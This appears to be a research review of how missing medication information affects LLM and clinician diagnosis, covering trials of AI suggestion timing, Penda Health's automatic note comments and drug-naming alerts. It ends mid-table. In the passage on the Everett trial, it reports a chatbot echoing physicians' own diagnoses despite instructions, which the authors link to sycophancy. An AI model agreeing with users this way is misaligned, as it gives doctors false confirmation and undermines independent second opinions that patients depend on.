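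Given the full scenario, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group without an assigned LLM did better than they did. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, so the rate fell by about 26 percentage points while people described the problem and the model responded. It fell by at least another 34 points because people left the relevant condition out of their answers.

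Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person gave only part of the necessary information in the first message, and in seven of those the person added more symptoms later. Clinicians know better which details matter, so they would probably leave out fewer. But a doctor who already suspects pneumonia has little reason to mention last week's bladder infection.

The researchers also ran the experiment with LLMs playing the patients. The results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them. Most recent tests of whether LLMs ask for missing information use simulated patients or written records, so their results may be too optimistic.

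### Why the answer can sound certain

A tool can report a high probability from incomplete input without any fault in its arithmetic. Let x be the findings it receives and m the fact that the patient recently started a medicine that can injure the lungs. A tool with no access to m can at best return an average over patients with and without such a medicine:

P(pneumonia | x) = P(pneumonia | x, m) × P(m | x) + P(pneumonia | x, not m) × P(not m | x)

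In an invented example, 1,000 patients have symptoms and X-rays that look the same to the software. Twenty have just started such a medicine, and 10 of them have pneumonia. Of the other 980, 900 have it. The tool should then report a 91% chance of pneumonia for everyone, because 910 of the 1,000 have it, but the right figure for the 20 patients on the medicine is 50%. Checking the tool's scores against what patients turned out to have may not reveal this problem, because 91% of the patients with a score of 91% would have pneumonia.

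LLMs can also assume facts they have not been given. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested models on clinical decisions with some of the necessary items removed. In 81.6% of the errors analysed, the model had assumed plausible values for the missing items and drawn a definite conclusion from them. For the woman with the opacity, that might mean assuming she takes no medicines because none were mentioned. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that clinicians handle silence differently because they know a patient may not have mentioned something because nobody asked. It cites a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which leading models did not become more cautious when given less of the patient's history.

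Telling a model that details may be missing seems to do little by itself. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added such warnings to 500 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5 answered 82% to 84% correctly whatever the warning. The researchers removed no facts from the questions, so the right answers stayed the same, which makes this result less worrying. GPT-5's stated confidence was also slightly below its actual accuracy. A model that does well on this test could still miss a real gap in a patient's history.

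In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on them. Two independent clinicians read a sample of 50 answers. One judged that 52% responded suitably to the gap, and the other 70%. AI judges mostly gave higher figures, from 66% to 84%. Some deletions removed nothing important, but among the 28 answers where the author judged that clinically relevant information was missing, the clinicians' figures were 46% and 68%. So roughly a third to a half of those answers were too definite.

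Real omissions may be harder for a model to detect than those in the sample, where 24 of the 33 shortened messages stopped in the middle of a word, a clear sign that something was missing. A prompt that describes a patient's cough but leaves out nitrofurantoin still reads as complete.

### Whether LLMs ask about medicines

In *MedDialBench* (April 2026), Luo, Jiang and Wu had five LLMs question patients played by another LLM. One patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, stiffness and confusion. In one version, the patient also invented a headache and a painful neck, which suggested meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medicines, learned that the patient took haloperidol, an antipsychotic, and made the right diagnosis. The other four models diagnosed meningitis, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which never asked about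 medicines.

This case involved only one conversation per model, which is too little evidence for choosing a product. Over all 85 cases with the same kind of misleading patient, Claude and Gemini were each right 36.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 40.0% of the time. The case shows that a capable model, like a doctor, may fail to ask an obvious question once the findings fit a familiar disease.

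The five models obtained 72% to 83% of the facts that each cooperative patient could have told them. When patients held facts back, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. More persistent questioning recovered some of the hidden facts, so this failure is partly fixable.

Other tests also find that models stop gathering information early. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that 32 models, which could request one item at a time, obtained 56.8% of the available diagnostic information in the first round and 25.7% in the third. Some requested only one or two items in the third round before answering. Models that gathered more tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), but this may only be because better models do both. An editorial in Optometric Management describes a lecture where audience members showed a retinal photograph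 to their usual AI tools and added further findings as the speaker revealed them. The AI suggested useful questions but never requested the deciding fact, the patient's blood pressure. When given the figure, it classified the case as an emergency.

Asking more questions does not guarantee better answers. In 2024, a test called MediQ found that simply instructing LLMs to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested current models on 50 synthetic cases, each shown with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its information. GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or refer the case to a clinician. The three models did not all make the same choice in 137 of the 200 situations.

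Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases whether it had three-quarters of the information or all of it. Qwen asked for more in half of the cases where it already had everything. Yang and Wu also compared the fact Qwen asked for with one chosen at random:

| After one more fact | Fact Qwen chose | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen gave the correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
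| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The chosen fact seems to have made Qwen more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable, although 105 comparisons are too few to be confident in either of the first two differences. The cases were artificial, and nobody had established when asking was the right choice. GPT also ran with its reasoning setting turned off, so it may do better in ordinary use. For a hospital, the disagreement between models is probably the most useful finding. A result for one product is weak evidence about another, so the hospital has to test the product it uses.

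### Running the same case with and without the medicine

The simplest test is to submit the same invented patient several times, changing only the medicine entry. *MedClarify* (2026) used a similar method. It hid one category of information at a time, such as symptoms or laboratory results, and found that an LLM's diagnoses were less accurate than when it had the complete case. Medicines were not a separate category among the six, so a hospital would need to add them.

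For the nitrofurantoin case, every version describes a 72-year-old woman with one day of fever, dry cough and breathlessness, a lung opacity, and burning on passing urine that began eight days ago. A doctor and a pharmacist should agree on the expected results before anyone runs the test:

| Medicine entry | Expected result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin, first dose eight days ago, still taking it; ramipril, same dose for three years | A reaction to nitrofurantoin is on the list of causes to check | No drug reaction, or ramipril named as the likely cause |
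| No medicine list | The reaction moves down or disappears, and the answer asks about medicines | The answer assumes that she takes none |
| Nitrofurantoin, first dose today; ramipril unchanged | The reaction moves well down | It stays where it was |
| Nitrofurantoin, seven-day course, ended two days ago; ramipril unchanged | The reaction stays on the list | It disappears because the drug is no longer "current" |

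Pneumonia may well stay first in every version. This is not a failure, since pneumonia is much more common than the drug reaction. The results to record are where the drug reaction ranks and whether the tool names the right medicine.

If the reaction ranks the same with the full list and with none, the tool is not using the list to rank causes. It may be giving sound general advice to consider medicines in any patient with a new opacity, but the doctor should not take the reaction's rank as a judgment about this patient. If the rank also stays the same when the first dose comes after the symptoms, the tool has probably responded to the drug's name and not used the date. Moving the start date back three years would be a less useful test, because long use of nitrofurantoin can damage the lungs slowly, so it isn't clear how far the ranking should move.

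LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so each version needs several runs, each in a new conversation. Suppose the reaction appears in 9 of 10 runs with the medicine list and 1 of 10 without it. If the list made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 such tests. A result of 6 against 4 would be very weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three.

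To check whether the tool receives medicines from the patient record, the tester should enter nitrofurantoin in the medicine list of a test record, as staff would for a real patient, then repeat the run with the same words typed into the prompt. If the ranking changes only when someone types the drug's name, the model can use the information but isn't receiving it from the record, which is a fault the supplier can fix. An image classifier with no input for medicines doesn't need this test, since its inventory already shows that it can't receive them.

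One patient is too few to judge a product. *CLExEval* (2026) describes a way to build a larger set of test cases. Clinicians ranked the most important clues in 40 cases, then made five versions of each with progressively fewer clues, keeping the text natural. A hospital could do the same with medicines that its own staff have missed. It should also include cases where a recent medicine did not cause the illness, because otherwise a tool that attributed every illness to a drug would get a perfect score.

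### Giving the tool the whole record

Some systems can read a patient's entire record, which should reduce the number of recorded medicines that the tool isn't told about. An old prescription may be several screens away from the X-ray, and a busy doctor may not look for it. A doctor whom Clark and colleagues interviewed described making a decision and then having someone point out "a drug that was given". Software with access to the record could flag such a drug at night, when there may be no colleague to ask.

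LLMs can help identify drug causes when they have the relevant details, as Claude did in the haloperidol case once it had asked for them. *AI-Assisted Recognition of Suspected Piperacillin–Tazobactam–Associated DRESS Syndrome* (2026), a case report on a conference poster by DeSante, Packel and colleagues, describes how AI helped recognize a suspected reaction to an antibiotic combination. DRESS is a severe, delayed drug reaction that typically combines fever and a rash with damage to internal organs. A single success shows that such help is possible but not how common it is, and doctors are less likely to write up cases where a chatbot missed the drug.

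There is better evidence that AI can check statements against a long record. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. That figure covers only statements already in a summary, so it doesn't measure whether AI can notice that a summary never mentions nitrofurantoin.

Giving the tool more of the record also gives it the record's mistakes, and false information may do more damage than missing information. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 points when patients withheld facts and by 22.4 points when they invented them. Invented symptoms are only loosely comparable to errors in a medicine list, but records do list medicines that patients never took. One of the AI-written notes in Fox and colleagues' audit listed two antibiotics as prescribed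 when the clinician had only offered a choice between them. A tool using that note could attribute a symptom to a drug the patient never took.

The record also contains the doctors' own opinions. If a doctor writes "likely pneumonia" and an LLM then reads the note and suggests pneumonia, the doctor may take this as a second opinion, though it could largely repeat the first. The same double counting occurs when a radiologist and an AI rely on the same shadow. A hospital can check for this by running the test record with and without the doctor's working diagnosis in the notes. If the drug reaction drops off the list whenever the notes mention pneumonia, the longer input has made the tool worse at finding what the doctor overlooked.

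Fuller input solves only part of the problem. It should help most when a medicine is correctly recorded but hard to find. It can't help with the ibuprofen from the supermarket or the doses the woman took after her course should have ended, unless someone asks her and records the answer before the tool runs.

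## Deciding when the clinician sees the suggestion

Image software can label an X-ray while a nurse is still taking the patient's history. The doctor may read "probable opacity" before hearing that the patient takes nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that can damage the lungs. A hospital can often choose whether to show the software's suggestion first, hold it back until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis, or limit the software to commenting on what the clinician has already written.

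Showing the suggestion first helps clinicians who would not have thought of the right diagnosis themselves, and they see it early enough for it to influence what they ask. But they may anchor on it. Clinicians who give their own diagnosis before seeing the suggestion can form a view from the history alone, though they may then be reluctant to change it. Software that comments on the clinician's notes can point out gaps without being the first to offer a diagnosis, but it works only from what someone has recorded.

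### AI first or clinician first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared consulting AI before and after making a diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour, using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the chatbot and could read its five possible diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, read its analysis, and kept or changed their answers.

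In both groups, the chatbot could also combine the two opinions in a table. The table marked each candidate diagnosis as the physician's, the AI's or both, and gave a short critique of the evidence for and against it. Physicians could then discuss the case with the chatbot before submitting a final answer.

The physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% with the AI second and 85% with the AI first. The AI alone averaged 87%. Both improvements over conventional resources were statistically significant, but the 3-point gap between AI first and AI second was not (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so part of that group's improvement could have come from taking a second look.

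The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups scored within half a point of each other on how well they listed the findings for and against each diagnosis. Seeing the AI first seems to have changed physicians' decisions more than what they noticed in the case.

The AI-first group was also slightly quicker, taking about 10.5 minutes a case compared with 11.5 for the AI-second group, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians in the AI-second group who had not followed the instructions in every case, the difference grew to about a minute and a half and became significant.

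In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, or 8%. Nearly all of those 12 lost only one point out of four. The AI-first group gave no answers beforehand, so the trial can't show how often the AI led those physicians to a worse answer than they would have given alone.

Showing the AI's suggestion first probably worked well in this study partly because the AI was good. Everett and colleagues suspect that a suggestion is more persuasive before clinicians have finished their own assessment. That helps when the suggestion is right, but the researchers planted no errors to test what happens when it is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that seeing the suggestion first instead of second adds 5 points when the AI is right and subtracts 20 when it is wrong. Seeing it first is then better only if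 the AI is right more than 80% of the time. For overlooked medicines, the relevant figure is the AI's accuracy in patients whose medicine made them ill, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy.

### When the AI has read the doctor's answer

Asking the clinician to answer first is meant to give the patient two independent opinions. In this trial the opinions often weren't independent, because the AI seems to have anchored on the physician's answer.

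The custom instructions told the chatbot to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. To check whether it had done so, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group. In 48% of the AI-second cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses. In the AI-first group, where the AI had produced its lists without seeing anyone's answers, only 3% of lists contained all three diagnoses that a physician had given for the same case. For recommended next steps, overlap was complete in 52% of the AI-second cases and 24% of the AI-first cases.

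The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample covered only two of the six vignettes and the researchers used another AI model to judge whether two diagnoses matched. But the gap between 14 of 29 cases (48%) and one of 29 (3%) is unlikely to be due to chance. Everett and colleagues connect it with sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users.

If the doctor treating the 72-year-old woman types "pneumonia, heart failure, pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) and the AI repeats all three, its list of five has room for only two diagnoses the doctor hadn't considered. The doctor may also take the overlap as confirmation. In the trial, 96% of the AI-first group and 97% of the AI-second group said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, and Kourtidis and colleagues found that more confident doctors search less.

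Software could keep the AI's analysis independent by sending the case without the doctor's answer, storing the result, and showing it only after the doctor has answered. It would also have to leave out any working diagnosis in the notes. A second request could then compare the two opinions. The trial did not test this arrangement, but it gives some reason to prefer it to an instruction, which did not reliably keep the analysis independent.

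It is unclear how much the combined view contributed. Both groups had access to it, so there is no way to compare results with and without it, and the chatbot failed to display it in 10% of the AI-second cases. Everett and colleagues credit the custom system with the improvement because an earlier trial, with the same cases and scoring, had found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. But 32% of the physicians in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one. In the new trial, a researcher also showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, which prevented the kind of omission Bean and colleagues saw when people described a problem in their own words.

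As in other vignette studies, the cases supplied the facts, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have gathered them. In one exchange in the AI-first group, the chatbot stated that a patient had a fever, and a participant objected. The patient had felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. A clinician who had not yet taken the temperature could not have caught that error.

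### A list before the first question

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in which 297 GPs in England each diagnosed nine simulated patients online. The GPs had to ask for the facts about each patient, and a researcher on the telephone selected the answers. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, and in every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For example, a pulmonary embolism could be mistaken for a chest infection. The woman's doctors faced a similar problem, with pneumonia as the common disease.

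One group of GPs received no help. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list contained 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A third group gave a diagnosis and a plan first, then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out. For example, if a GP had asked about tenderness in the chest wall and learned there was none, the list left out inflammation of the rib cartilage. These GPs could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis or plan.

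| When the GP saw the list | Correct diagnoses | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63% | 60% to 67% |
| Before asking questions | 69% | 66% to 73% |
| After giving a diagnosis | 65% | 62% to 70% |

Only the early list produced a statistically significant improvement over no list, about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The late list's small effect is disappointing, because showing GPs the diagnoses they haven't ruled out seems a good way to counter premature closure. The GPs may already have made up their minds by the time they saw it. However, Kostopoulou and colleagues don't report a direct test of early against late, and the ranges for the two groups overlap, so the trial doesn't establish that early is better.

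The researchers detected no effect on how many questions the GPs asked or how long they took. If the early list improved accuracy without lengthening the search, it may have led GPs to ask different questions or make better use of the answers.

The early list was long and always included the correct diagnosis, so it was unlikely to anchor GPs on a wrong one. The trial did not test whether a list prompts GPs to ask about unrecorded medicines, because none of the nine correct diagnoses was a drug reaction and the background information included the patient's current medicines.

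The group then built a working tool, and *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* reports a test with actors as patients. Thirty-four GPs each saw six patients with their usual record system and, on another day, six different patients with the tool. The tool displayed a list of possible diagnoses as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit, and reordered it as the GP entered symptoms and signs. The GPs made the correct diagnosis in 49.5% of consultations without the tool and 58.3% with it. Consultations averaged 13.7 minutes without the tool and 14.4 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

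Every GP used the tool in the second session, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers found no statistically significant practice effect within either session, but they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by at least 10% with each successive patient in both sessions. If that trend were real and carried over between sessions, it could account for the whole gain.

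The clearest change was in the record. GPs entered an average of 12.35 coded symptoms and signs per patient with the tool and 1.64 without it, about 7.5 times as many. Without the tool, they may have asked much the same questions but typed the answers as ordinary text or left them out. An extra 40 seconds would hardly be enough time to ask 7.5 times as many questions.

When GPs record findings may matter as much as how many they record. Without the tool, 73.5% of the GPs wrote in the record only at the end of the consultation. The researchers point out that by then a doctor may remember and record mainly what fits the final diagnosis. With the tool, the GPs had to enter findings during the consultation to update the list. A cough or a start date is then less likely to be left out because it doesn't fit the diagnosis, and any other software that reads the record can use it.

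### Software that comments on the notes

Doctors often don't ask for advice when they need it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of a diagnostic program in children's clinics, where junior doctors sought and examined its advice only about 2% of the time.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, had more success with a button in its record system. Clinicians pressed it and chose one of four prompts, which sent material from the record to an LLM (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). But they used it in only about 60% of visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*), so Penda replaced it with a version that runs automatically.

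The new version, AI Consult, runs whenever the clinician moves on after typing in one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines. It sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, and the answer usually comes back within three seconds. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a safety-critical problem, such as missing vital signs, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

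AI Consult can comment on the history before the clinician chooses a diagnosis, and on the diagnosis before she prescribes. Penda considered running it only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but testing showed that by then clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which such a comment led to a new finding. A four-month-old boy had a fever and a stuffy nose, and Vyonne Njeri, the clinician, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert advised her to check his heart because the record showed a high heart rate. She then listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

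Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Penda had assigned about half of its clinicians to use it, at random within each clinic. Most were clinical officers, who deliver much of Kenya's primary care after three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These are the results from March and April 2025, after a month for clinicians to get used to it:

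| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | 95% range | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

Errors fell most in history and examination, the category that would include an overlooked symptom or medicine. But the physicians rated only the notes, so a clinician who had always asked about medicines and now wrote down the answers would appear to have improved. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, so an independent test would be desirable.

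Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. The gap was largest in visits where the tool ran many times, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra minutes responding to it.

### Where the comments fail

Clinicians can carry on without acting on an alert. At first, those who could see the red alerts left at least one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how they compared with others. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% for the rest. In the first month, before this effort, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were much smaller and not statistically significant. A hospital that installed similar software without the coaching might get results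 closer to those of the first month.

Penda's alert settings are more worrying for overlooked medicines. In early tests, red alerts for missing parts of the history appeared too often. The requests were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to document far more than they were used to. Penda therefore changed the tool to allow more gaps. That was probably sensible, since clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them. But the new setting might suppress requests such as a question about recent medicines.

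The tool also runs only when someone types. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit. Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 safety reports and found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But in three, the tool could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before the end of care. Another patient received a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy, and the tool did not suggest a safer alternative.

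### A second trial at the same clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult at Penda again in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The new trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended. It added one clinic, for a total of 16, and used what they call an "almost identical" tool, again with GPT-4o. Three people are authors of both papers. The Gates Foundation funded the new trial, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the results.

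The new trial is a stronger test because the researchers followed up nearly all the patients, whereas only about 39% answered the eight-day follow-up call in the earlier study. But it is not an independent replication, because many of the same clinicians probably took part in both studies. Some in the new control group may have learned from the tool a few weeks earlier. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer initial red alerts as the weeks passed, which suggests they were learning from it. Any such learning in the control group would make the tool look less useful in the second trial.

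Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. All three differences were statistically significant. These ratings, too, came from the written record, and clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into it, so some of the better notes may contain the AI's reasoning rather than the clinician's.

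The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). WEMU reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others.

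The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, so an effect that big is unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains possible. Co-author Bilal Mateen told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Better notes and diagnoses might also have little effect on patients who would mostly have recovered anyway.

Clinicians still disregarded much of the advice. The physicians judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% in part, and did not follow the rest. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool need not add the three and a half minutes seen in the earlier study.

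### Choosing an order for each setting

None of these trials reports separate results for patients whose medicine had made them ill, so recommendations for such patients go beyond the evidence.

| Setting | Order to try | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GP sees a new complaint with many possible causes | A broad list before the first question | GPs diagnosed simulated patients more accurately | A list that included drug reactions would prompt questions about medicines |
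| A doctor wants a second opinion on a fully documented case | Either, with the AI working from the case alone | Both orders improved scores; AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps | Clinician first is safer if the AI often misses drug reactions |
| Image software labels a stable patient's X-ray | Symptoms and medicines recorded first, then the label | No direct test in these trials | An early label could cut short the history |
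| Image software flags a possible emergency, such as a collapsed lung | The label at once, with medicines checked as soon as treatment allows | No direct test in these trials | Delay could do more harm than anchoring |
| Clinicians at a busy clinic write notes during the visit | Automatic comments at each stage | Notes and diagnoses received better ratings; patients did not clearly do better | Comments would reveal missing medicines if the settings allowed such questions |

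If the patient is stable, the doctor loses little by spending a few minutes on the history before seeing the AI's label for the image. Withholding the label until staff enter the history would fail if they began typing "no recent medicines" just to unlock it, so a hospital would have to check what they entered.

Some clinicians may do better without seeing the AI's prediction, as Agarwal and colleagues calculated for radiologists. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for software to choose case by case whether to consult a person and how to present the AI's answer. They tested it on simulated and previously recorded responses, so it isn't yet ready to guide hospital practice.

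A hospital could also combine these arrangements. For the woman on nitrofurantoin, a list that included drug reactions could appear when the nurse entered "breathless". The X-ray label could follow once the doctor had recorded the woman's medicines, and an automatic check could run when the doctor typed "pneumonia". Each step would give the doctor another chance to notice the drug, but also more to read. Penda's experience suggests that clinicians would start to ignore the prompts if too many appeared.

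## Designing the screen and the prompts

Once a hospital has decided when clinicians see an AI suggestion, it has to decide what appears beside it. The most direct design for stopping doctors from overlooking a medicine is an alert that names it. Researchers have tested such alerts in a large randomized trial, but only for kidney damage.

### Alerts that name a medicine

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) included 5,060 patients with acute kidney injury, an abrupt decline in kidney function, at four US teaching hospitals. Software detected the injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Each patient had a current order for at least one of three kinds of medicine: anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, a group of blood-pressure drugs that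 includes ramipril, and proton pump inhibitors (PPIs), which reduce stomach acid.

For half of the patients, chosen at random, a pop-up appeared when a clinician opened the page for ordering treatment. It displayed the creatinine level and trend, listed the medicines in question, prompted the clinician to consider why the patient needed them, and linked to the page for stopping them. Each clinician saw it at most once every 24 hours for the same patient. For the other half, the software logged the alert without displaying it.

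Clinicians stopped more medicines when they saw the alert:

| Medicine stopped within 24 hours | With the alert | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three kinds | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkiller | 82% | 79% |
| Blood-pressure drug | 71% | 62% |
| PPI | 22% | 17% |

The overall difference is about one extra patient in 19. The difference for painkillers was not statistically significant, probably because doctors already stopped them in most patients without the alert.

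The benefit to patients is less clear. Within 14 days, 23.1% of patients in the alert group and 25.3% in the other group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. The difference was not statistically significant (relative risk 0.92, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.01). The trial was large enough to detect a 20% relative reduction, so a benefit that big is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

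Patients taking PPIs did better with the alert (27% had a bad outcome, against 31% without it), but stopping the PPI can't be the main reason. With the alert, clinicians stopped PPIs in about five more patients per 100, and about four fewer per 100 had a bad outcome. To explain the whole benefit, stopping the drug would have had to prevent a bad outcome in four of every five extra patients who stopped. That is implausible when only 31% of patients without the alert had a bad outcome. Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping PPIs accounted for about 11% of the effect. The alert may have led clinicians to improve other parts of these patients' care, or the result may be due to chance.

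Naming the medicine seems to help. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes an earlier trial by Wilson's group in which 1,201 patients were assigned to an alert about the kidney injury and 1,192 to usual care. The two groups received similar numbers of kidney-damaging medicines. But in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a meta-analysis of kidney alerts, patients were about 25% less likely to receive anti-inflammatory painkillers after the injury if an alert was in use, though there was no clear change for blood-pressure drugs. The studies differed considerably, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from naming a medicine.

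An alert for the woman on nitrofurantoin would be harder to design. Software can detect kidney injury from repeated measurements of one substance, but no single blood test identifies a lung reaction to a drug. The kidney alert also used current hospital orders, which would not include an antibiotic from another clinic. A more suitable alert might appear when a patient has a new lung opacity and was recently dispensed a medicine that can injure the lungs, even if the course has ended.

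The trial's prescribing result is also weak evidence about diagnosis, because a doctor can stop ibuprofen as a precaution without deciding whether it damaged the kidneys. To test an alert as a diagnostic aid, researchers would need to ask doctors what they thought had caused the illness and check whether they recorded that suspicion for the next doctor.

### A time line beside the suggestion

An alert covers only the medicines its designers chose in advance, but a time line lets the doctor look for others. If the screen showed medicines and symptoms on one time line, directly below the software's suggestion, the doctor could see that the woman's fever began eight days after her first dose of nitrofurantoin.

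Some clinicians will examine such a display more closely than others. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a tool that displays a patient's estimated risk over time and the factors contributing to it. Clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, especially junior ones, rated these features highly. In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine senior clinicians examined the underlying data much more thoroughly than the three juniors, who relied more on the tool's summary.

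Three juniors are too few to support a general rule, and the tool plotted risk, not symptoms and medicines. But if the pattern is common, a doctor who doesn't know that nitrofurantoin can injure the lungs may also be less likely to explore the chart. The screen should mark recent changes clearly, so that the doctor doesn't have to open each medicine to see them.

Clinicians may miss information that takes several clicks to reach. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used a sepsis module from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. The module could show how much each factor contributed to its risk score, but only one of the six knew this.

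A timeline also needs to distinguish an empty period from an unknown one. If nobody has asked about medicines, a blank row looks like evidence that the patient took none. Labeling the row "Not yet asked" would be more accurate and would remind the doctor to ask.

### Saying what the software did not use

A notice can also show which information the software used and which it did not. Beside the X-ray result, it might read, "This result uses the image only. The software did not consider medicines or symptoms." The doctor would then know that the software had not ruled out a drug reaction.

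No published trial appears to have tested such a notice with clinicians. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) reports the nearest evidence, an online experiment in which participants made predictions with the help of a model that lacked some relevant information. Prompts about the missing information changed how participants combined it with the model's output, but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. The effect varied with how much participants already knew about the subject.

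Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists knew that the AI had read only the image, yet they still combined its predictions poorly with their own judgment. A notice may therefore need to do more than describe the software in general terms. It could report what happened to this patient's information and suggest what to do about it. These examples are untested:

| What happened | Possible notice | Next step |
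|---|---|---|
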